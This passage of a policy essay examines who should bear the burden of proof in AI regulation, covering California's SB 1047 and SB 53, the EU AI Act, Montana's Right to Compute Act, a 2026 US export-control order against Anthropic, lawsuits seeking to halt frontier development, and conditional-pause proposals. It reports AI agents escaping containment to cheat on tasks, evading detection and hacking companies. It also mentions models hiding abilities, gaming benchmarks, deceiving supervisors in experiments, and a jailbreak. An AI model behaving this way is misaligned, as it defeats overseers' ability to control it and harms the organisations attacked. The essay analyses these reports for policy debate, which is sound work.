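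Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest leaving a margin of safety and erring on the side of caution when data are limited. In the hacking example, a regulator might require stronger safeguards once amateurs with the model solve 25% of the tasks, rather than waiting until they match the trainees' 40%. A margin allows for measurement error only if the test measures the right thing. If the practice software is nothing like a power station's, or the model is hiding its abilities, a score of 15% would be no more reassuring than one of 25%.

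People disagree about how well safety cases work, even in older industries. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say they provide false assurance, partly because it is hard to write a good case or recognize a bad one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed the method. The company that writes the case also wants to release the product, so reviewers need the time, skill and independence to look for weak claims.

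Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, doubts that companies are ready for this kind of review. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says even that is generous. She writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks. She also finds the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove.

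If Cotra is right, requiring a convincing safety case for a system that could overpower its makers would currently amount to banning it. A planner may welcome this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that an inability to understand very advanced AI may itself be useful to know about. But a legislature that wants a ban should debate it as a ban, including its drawbacks, rather than adopt one by accident by setting a standard that nobody could meet.

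### The evidence for restriction

People who want restrictions would also struggle to meet a demanding standard, because much of their evidence consists of forecasts. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put it at about 5 to 10%. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so these estimates can't be checked against past results the way weather forecasts can. Skill at building AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Toby Ord considers AI the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but he still called the case for that threat the most speculative in his book *The Precipice*.

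Forecasts of human extinction from AI can reasonably start from a low probability, as long as it is high enough for new evidence to matter. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that they should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct, but no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Surveys are weak evidence about the size of the risk and better evidence that informed people take it seriously. Their concern may be enough to justify tests and disclosure, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous.

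By 2026, planners could also point to real incidents. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September, says the agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

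A participant in the 2023 debate had raised a similar case, asking whether the opponent of the pause would support regulation before training if people saw a single system escape control and managed to shut it down. Compared with a survey, the incidents are much better evidence that containment can fail and that agents can act against instructions, because one failure refutes a claim that the containment is secure. Companies also took the incidents seriously. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety.

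But the agents were apparently cheating on tasks, which is far less serious than trying to overpower humanity, and people were able to investigate what they had done. To use these incidents to argue that AI threatens human extinction, a planner needs evidence that more capable agents would pursue larger goals and that nobody could stop them. Nobody can work out how often agents escape without also knowing how many ran without trouble, and the companies hold most of that information.

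Laboratory demonstrations have a different weakness. If researchers search for bad behavior in an artificial situation and a model deceives its supervisor once in 1,000 attempts, they have shown that it can, but not that it would in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a staged scenario may misbehave because misbehavior seems to fit the story. The experiment on pleasing graders has similar limits because the researchers planted the beliefs themselves and used versions of o3 without safety training. It shows how a tendency grew during one training run, not how strong the tendency is in the products people use.

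Still, this evidence does not have to be as complete as a developer's safety case. Even when both sides are equally honest, it is harder to prove that a danger is absent than to show that it is possible, because a demonstration can prove that a model has an ability but no number of failed attempts can prove that it lacks one. A fair rule would account for this, for example by asking developers for a thorough search rather than proof that nothing remains to be found.

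Planners must also show that their restriction would work, and their evidence for this is thin. One safety researcher has tentatively estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% with roughly today's level of effort to about 7% under a strong international agreement. Both figures are personal judgments about situations nobody has observed. A planner who dismisses a company's safety case because it relies on expert opinion should be equally cautious about these estimates.

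### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. A United Nations scientific panel also warned in July 2026 that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

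The evidence is also stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers that may come with future capabilities, researchers rely on theory, modelling and controlled experiments. A government that demanded equally strong evidence for every risk would therefore regulate fake videos long before it regulated to prevent a loss of control, regardless of which was the larger problem.

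The computer scientist Stephen Casper and two co-authors made this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but they think too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways governments could do this.

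Rishi Bommasani and co-authors defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want scientific understanding rather than hype to guide governments, but they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. Their position is closer to Casper's than the papers' titles suggest. Casper and Bommasani both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations.

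They are right to agree about producing evidence. Requiring proof that a system is dangerous before letting outsiders look for the danger would be circular. Disclosure and outside testing also cost much less than a ban, and their results could support either side, since testers might find that a feared capability does not exist. In the earlier calculation about waiting, a delay was worthwhile only if it had a high enough chance *q* of revealing a real danger in time. Disclosure and testing raise *q*, and can do so without any delay.

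The harder disagreement is about what to do if the new evidence is still unclear when a company wants to train a much stronger system. Casper and his co-authors give a good reason not to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety, but their argument does not establish that a government should stop the training run. Bommasani and his co-authors make a good case for policy that responds to science, though the results may not arrive in time. If a legislature takes two years to pass a disclosure law and another year to receive the first useful results, the law may describe models that companies have already replaced several times.

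### Who should produce the evidence

One possible rule would require whoever controls the evidence to produce it. Judge Weeramantry's argument about France's nuclear tests supports a similar rule, and Buhl and colleagues note that AI developers have earlier and better information about their systems than regulators do. The rule would make a company hand over its test results and incident records, but would not by itself make the company prove that its system was safe.

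AI companies currently decide much of what outsiders can learn. Barrett and colleagues found that businesses building products on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models, but developers do not make them available. A hospital that buys an AI system may therefore have to defend using a component whose risks it cannot examine.

Outside evaluators have a similar problem. For an earlier report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent companies a list of questions. Each question had to be obviously connected to that risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training in detail and then follow up on whatever looked strange. Lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and new ideas came up once more people could see it.

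Cotra therefore thinks that checking companies' existing claims is less urgent than producing much more evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that worked. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from speed than company employees, could form their own views. They could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack was not fully open, since it described the methods but omitted the evaluators' prompts and code.

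Plan A would go much further, with what its supporters call total research transparency. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a company's own researchers could see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay secret, and so would the models' weights (the numbers that training produces and that someone would need to run a copy). Outsiders would not have to know in advance which facts mattered, and rival companies' engineers could spot a dangerous practice almost immediately.

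This would thoroughly address the problem of private evidence, but companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Publishing a method for making AI more capable would also help people who ignored the agreement. These drawbacks may be acceptable within a treaty that limits everyone. A country acting alone would do better to give independent inspectors access to the records and let them publish their findings, withholding only details that would help someone cause harm.

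The rule has to cover governments too. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but did not publish it. If officials can restrict a model because of secret tests, its developer and everyone else will struggle to tell whether the restriction is justified. Researchers who use a demonstration to call for restrictions should also publish how many attempts they made and how they set up the scenario, along with the most alarming result.

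A duty to hand over every worrying result can also discourage a company from running tests. A regulator could respond by requiring certain tests and by assuming the worst about any question that a company could have investigated cheaply but did not. Courts sometimes draw a similar inference when a party destroys or withholds documents.

A regulator can fairly hold a company's silence against it only when the company could have found the answer. Suppose a regulator asks how often a model broke out of its test environment last year. The company has the logs, so its silence should count against it. But if the regulator asks whether a system ten times as capable would remain under human control, the company may disclose every file it has and still be unable to answer. The regulator then can't infer anything about the company's honesty from its silence, and can't settle whether the company may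 go ahead by requiring it to produce evidence.

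## Laws that place the burden on developers, on the state or on plaintiffs

A law about AI also has to cover cases where full disclosure doesn't settle whether the AI is safe. Governments have done this in several ways. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent disasters from very large models. The governor vetoed it, and the legislature later passed a milder bill, SB 53. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess AI they sell for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Montana's Right to Compute Act requires the state to justify restrictions on computing. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered a voluntary system for testing new models and, ten days later, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two new models. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models.

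The table gives what each text requires. The government never published its export control order, so that row describes what happened.

| Law or action | Trigger | Who must show what | Standard | If the evidence is missing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developer assesses the danger; attorney general proves a violation | Reasonable care against "critical harm" | Developer may release | Developer, then a court if the state sues |
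| SB 53 (2025) | A model trained with over 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developer discloses; attorney general proves a violation | Honest disclosure, and the developer's own published rules | Developer may release | Developer, then a court if the state sues |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Selling AI for a listed use, or in certain products | Provider shows that the system meets the requirements | Listed requirements, with "acceptable" remaining risk | Provider may not sell | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body; regulators can check |
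| Montana (2025) | A state or local restriction on lawful private computing | Government justifies the restriction | Necessary, narrow and serving a compelling interest | Restriction fails | Presumably a court |
| US voluntary framework (June 2026) | A model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | Developer may offer the model for testing | None for release | Developer may release | Developer |
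| US export controls (June 2026) | Commerce Department's security concern | Anthropic had to satisfy the department | Unpublished | Models stayed off the market | Commerce Department |
| Nonprofits' suit (November 2026) | Plaintiffs' complaint | Plaintiffs prove unlawful practices and their own loss | More likely than not | Development continues | Judge |

None of these measures was designed to settle the whole dispute between planners and decentralists. Europe's list of high-risk uses mostly covers decisions that affect individuals, such as who gets a loan, and the American framework mainly covers hacking. Even SB 1047, which came closest to the planners' concerns, would have applied in only one state and did not address a race between countries.

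### From reasonable care to disclosure in California

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), became easier for developers to satisfy as it went through the legislature. One early version excused a developer from most of the bill's duties if, before training a model, the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A later draft changed this to "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have one. The version that reached the governor required reasonable care.

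These standards could produce different results for the same company. Suppose a developer carefully tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon and finds that it can't. A criminal then gets that help by a method no expert had thought of. If the developer had claimed to rule out such help, it was wrong, but it may well have taken reasonable care.

The final bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes committed by an AI acting with little oversight, and comparably grave harms. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, test it before release and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

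SB 1047 would have required developers to produce evidence but left the burden of persuasion with the state. People often described the bill as making companies prove their models safe, but no agency had to approve a release, and an attorney general who thought a company had been careless would have had to sue and persuade a court. The legal standard was also less novel than it may sound. Californians are already liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early draft. The main change was that the state could have acted before anyone was injured.

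Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, though smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. This criticism is fair for the danger from a small model trained on biology. It is less persuasive for loss of control, which most people who worry about it expect to come first from the most capable systems. A rule that applies before training also needs a trigger that a company can measure by then, and computing power is easier to measure in advance than danger.

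A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of it. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, so the law covers some dangers that arise before a release. The act also protects employees who report violations. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the act omits the "kill switch" and outside audits found in earlier proposals.

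SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company that hides an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks the rules in its own framework, but it does not require a model to be reasonably safe. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards if amateurs using its model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and then releases a model without the safeguards because amateurs solved only 55%. The state could have argued under SB 1047 that the release was careless, but under SB 53 the company has kept its promise. A company can make violations less likely by promising little, although a very weak framework might embarrass it in front of customers and investors.

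The penalties also shrank from SB 1047 to SB 53. For a first violation that did harm or created an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million if that cost was $1 billion. BillTrack50, which tracks state legislation, lists the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million.

California therefore kept most of the duty to produce evidence but dropped the duty to be careful. This is a sensible first step if the main problem is that outsiders know too little, and it gives a later legislature better information for writing a stricter law. But if the disclosures revealed an alarming model that complied with its developer's framework, SB 53 would not let the state stop the model's release.

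### Europe's assessments, and their postponement

The EU AI Act goes further than either California bill for the systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and make sure people can oversee it. The provider then signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements. A provider that cannot honestly sign may not sell the system, so missing evidence counts against the company.

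For most of the listed uses, however, the company assesses itself. This makes its burden of persuasion much lighter, because it is the first to decide whether it has met that burden. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for many products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. Regulators can ask a company to show that its system complies, but usually only after the system is on sale. The act also presumes that a system complies if the company follows official technical standards, so much of the argument takes place in the committees that write those standards.

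These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The National Law Review says the stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and it warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

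The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were late. This is a good reason, since companies cannot reliably meet a burden before anyone has explained how. But the legislators also had to choose what would happen in the meantime, and they let sales continue. Someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects in 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but without the records the act would have required.

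That interim default would be much harder to defend for a system that might escape human control. The AI Act's separate provisions for the most capable general-purpose models require providers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but they don't require a regulator's approval before release either.

### Montana puts the burden on the state

Montana's governor signed the *Right to Compute Act* on April 16, 2025. Under the act, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes, and so infringe their rights to property and free expression, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws restricting constitutional rights.

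The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centres. An earlier version from the Montana Legislature (2025) accepted only interests in public health or safety, so the final version lets the state cite a slightly wider range of interests.

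The act does not expressly assign the burden of proof or set how strong the proof must be. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, reads it as protecting computing unless the government can demonstrate its case. This is the natural reading of "demonstrably", and it makes the act the closest entry in the table to More's proactionary principle.

Suppose Montana limited very large training runs because its experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. Preventing a catastrophe is an interest of the highest order, so the state would probably pass that part of the test. It would have more trouble proving that the limit was necessary, because the experts might be wrong and companies could train the same model in Wyoming. Their 5% estimate is above the 2% threshold that made a restriction worthwhile in the earlier example. But under Montana's test, the severity of a harm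 counts toward the importance of the state's goal, and it isn't clear that severity can also make up for weak evidence.

Montana's test also applies to mild restrictions, because the act's definition of a government action includes any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the common use of a computer. On the three-factor scale, a short safety test would need much less justification than a ban. Montana applies the same legal standard to both, though a court might more easily find the safety test narrowly tailored.

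The act has other weaknesses. It binds only state and local government, does not affect federal law and creates no agency to enforce it. It protects only lawful purposes, so the legislature could make a dangerous kind of training unlawful and then argue that the act no longer covers it. A later legislature could also repeal it, although the act's supporters might still rely on the state constitutional rights it cites.

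Even this law requires anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. At one stage, the bill's title referred to required "shutdown capabilities" instead. The operator writes the risk management policy only after the system is in use, and does not have to show it to anyone before using the system.

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory withdrawal

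On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

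The order says that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's control over exports. A developer who read only the disclaimer might reasonably have concluded that it could refuse the tests and release its model.

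On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners defending computer systems. Three days later, the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone.

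Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. It also said no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

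Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more details. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it gave the exploit task to eight other models, including weaker ones and a Chinese one, and all of them succeeded. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from criminals.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. As Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had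 agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

In practice, Anthropic had the burden of persuasion. Its models stayed off the market until it satisfied an official, and it did not know in advance what would satisfy him. It's unclear whether Anthropic won the argument about the jailbreak. The department may have accepted that the danger was small, or it may have thought the danger was real but fixed by the new filter. Those would be very different precedents for the next company.

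On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for an order. Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned a different launch. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center, a progressive think tank that often opposes the administration, argues that complying with a request is no longer voluntary once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems right, even though the center has political reasons to say it. The text of the executive order never required OpenAI to prove anything, but the company still needed approval.

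### Proving a case in secret

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip equipment to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly.

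Secrecy makes it hard for the company to answer the government's case. Anthropic could test the jailbreak it had heard about, but if officials also had intelligence about a foreign attacker, that test would not have addressed it. Secrecy also leaves outsiders with a one-sided record, because almost everything the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. The government may have had a much better case than Anthropic's account suggests, and people who want restrictions on AI should be unhappy that nobody can check.

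Developers also cannot prepare to meet a secret standard. If a developer knows that officials will block any model that can be tricked into hacking better than the models already on sale, it can run that comparison before launch and fix what it finds. If it knows only that officials blocked a rival for some reason, it may spend that time lobbying instead. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Anthropic conceded that there was no agreed standard for when a government should act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use in an attack and how easy they are to find. This would be useful, though a government should be careful about letting companies write the test they must pass.

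Unpublished decisions can also raise suspicions of favoritism. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting the company. The speculation could be wrong, but officials cannot refute it without publishing the decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government might need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review.

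Officials have a good reason for some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals use it. But they could publish the standard, the legal basis and a general description of the danger, and show the technique itself to a judge in private. American law already has a model in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that the censors had to bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. Congress could adopt the same procedure without settling the open question of how far an AI model counts as speech. The government could then act immediately, but would have to justify its action in court within, say, two weeks.

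### Asking a court to stop development

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September, the state asked the judge for a temporary injunction against new OpenAI models without independent guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

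OpenAI may have paused for reasons unrelated to Florida, since its agents had escaped and attacked another company in July, but no court had required it to stop. Within four months, one company had lost its models under a policy that disclaimed licensing, and another had stopped training while the law allowed it to continue. The written default was a poor guide to both outcomes because companies also respond to officials who can hurt them in other ways, to publicity and to their own fears.

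Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order that would bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The states would have to prove their case to get the order, but OpenAI would then bear the burden of proof for every such model. Because no one can yet prove much about alignment, the order might amount to a ban.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund filed the broadest suit on November 12, joined by Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits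 Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. They include letting AI improve itself, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled by November 13, when the blog reported on the case.

In an ordinary California civil case, plaintiffs have to prove the facts essential to their claim by a preponderance of the evidence. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law also have to show that they themselves lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. A judge could reject that argument and dismiss the case without considering whether superintelligence is dangerous.

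The plaintiffs don't have access to the companies' internal records, so they rely heavily on what the companies have said. The complaint quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk, who said AI could cause "civilization destruction". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These statements make it hard for the defendants to call the fear absurd, but an executive's estimate is weaker evidence than the incidents of 2026 that the complaint cites, when AI agents escaped from OpenAI and other agents gained access to an Australian government health database. Those incidents would support an order to improve containment more directly than an order to stop development.

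The plaintiffs' chances may depend on which fact they have to prove. If they must show that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, Amodei's 25% is too low. But they also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. If they only have to show that the companies are imposing an unreasonable risk, they could win by proving that the risk of catastrophe is more likely than not around 25%, since hardly anyone would call that reasonable. The judge would then have to weigh the harm against the social value of the companies' work, and consider how much a freeze on five American companies would reduce the risk with Chinese developers only a few months behind.

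## Proposals that shift the burden at agreed thresholds

Some people want to agree in advance on when the burden of proof should shift. Developers would keep their ordinary freedom until a particular event happened or AI reached a particular level of ability. After that, they would have to show that going further was safe. In principle this suits both sides, because developers would bear the burden of proof when the danger is greatest, as planners want, and decentralists would avoid restrictions until there is some evidence for them.

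### Conditional pauses

In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, one participant opposed a flat ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and proposed a conditional pause instead. Companies would test each model on a standard set of tasks, such as the steps involved in copying itself onto other computers and continuing to run without help. If a model could do, say, 80% of the steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop building more capable models until it could show that the associated risks would not arise.

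This participant expected researchers to learn more during a later pause, because they would have more powerful models to study. A later pause might also last longer, because clearer evidence would make more people willing to accept it and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The participant conceded that a flat ban was easier to explain and harder to game. A conditional pause might start too late, but regulators could reduce that danger by setting the trigger low. Another participant objected that governments take years to negotiate a treaty, so they would have to start negotiating long before the trigger was reached.

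A trigger avoids an unnecessary pause if AI turns out to be safe, unless it goes off by mistake, but it does no good if it goes off too late. Suppose again that a pause causes a loss of 10 and halves a possible loss of 1,000, and that the trigger goes off by mistake in a fifth of the cases where AI is safe. The last column shows how often the trigger must go off in time, when AI is dangerous, to be better than both pausing now and never pausing.

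| Chance that the danger is real | Expected gain from pausing now | How often the trigger must work in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5 | 40% |
| 3% | 5 | 47% |
| 10% | 40 | 85% |
| 20% | 90 | 93% |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% should reject a pause now but could accept a conditional pause with a mediocre trigger, while someone who puts it at 20% needs a trigger that almost never fails. Planners who think disaster is fairly likely therefore have a good reason to be impatient with conditional pauses.

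### Buterin's triggers

In the argument over Plan A, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people like himself who don't. In July 2026, Vitalik Buterin suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as mass unemployment or a severe pandemic.

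People who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on which events would change their minds, and once they have promised to take an event seriously, it is harder for them to explain it away. Triggers based on unemployment or pandemics are also hard for AI companies to manipulate, because government statisticians measure unemployment and hospitals detect pandemics.

But neither event is closely connected to a loss of control. Mass unemployment would show that AI could do most jobs, but it might do them while still obeying people. A severe pandemic might be natural, and if someone had used AI to create it, many people might die before anyone proved that. A system could also escape human control while unemployment was still low. Buterin's triggers would work better as evidence that AI is not a normal technology than as a warning of the worst outcomes. The two sides would also need to agree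 on the details beforehand. If unemployment reached 15% during a recession, for example, they would probably disagree about how much of it AI had caused.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. They would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing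 an assessment. A judge in Washington, DC could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The bill has thresholds, but it would not shift the burden of persuasion to developers. If the evaluators could not tell whether a model was dangerous, the company could release it. The bill's threshold of fifty deaths is fairly low for a catastrophe, but its requirement that the risk be "imminent" is much stricter. If experts thought a model had a 5% chance of helping to build an uncontrollable successor in three years, the expected loss would be enormous, but the risk would probably not count as imminent.

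Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thinks the draft would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's models off the market in June without first persuading a judge. But people who disliked the secrecy of that order might consider involving a judge an improvement.

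Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft, and that the company said it would revise the bill. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June.

### Waiting periods and evolving limits

A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. The outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government pacing of the most advanced work.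 The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

A new model triggers the wait, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. In the earlier calculation, waiting was worthwhile when *pqL* was greater than *D*, the loss from delay. If a year's delay causes a loss of 10, three months' delay causes a loss of about 2.5. With a 5% danger and a possible loss of 1,000, the wait is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of revealing the danger in time, which is a modest requirement if evaluators spend the three months studying the model. Amodei's waiting period gives time to look for evidence, but it doesn't settle what happens if the evidence is still unclear when the wait ends. The company can presumably continue at that point unless the government has found grounds to stop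 it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose shifting the burden to developers. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman worry that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

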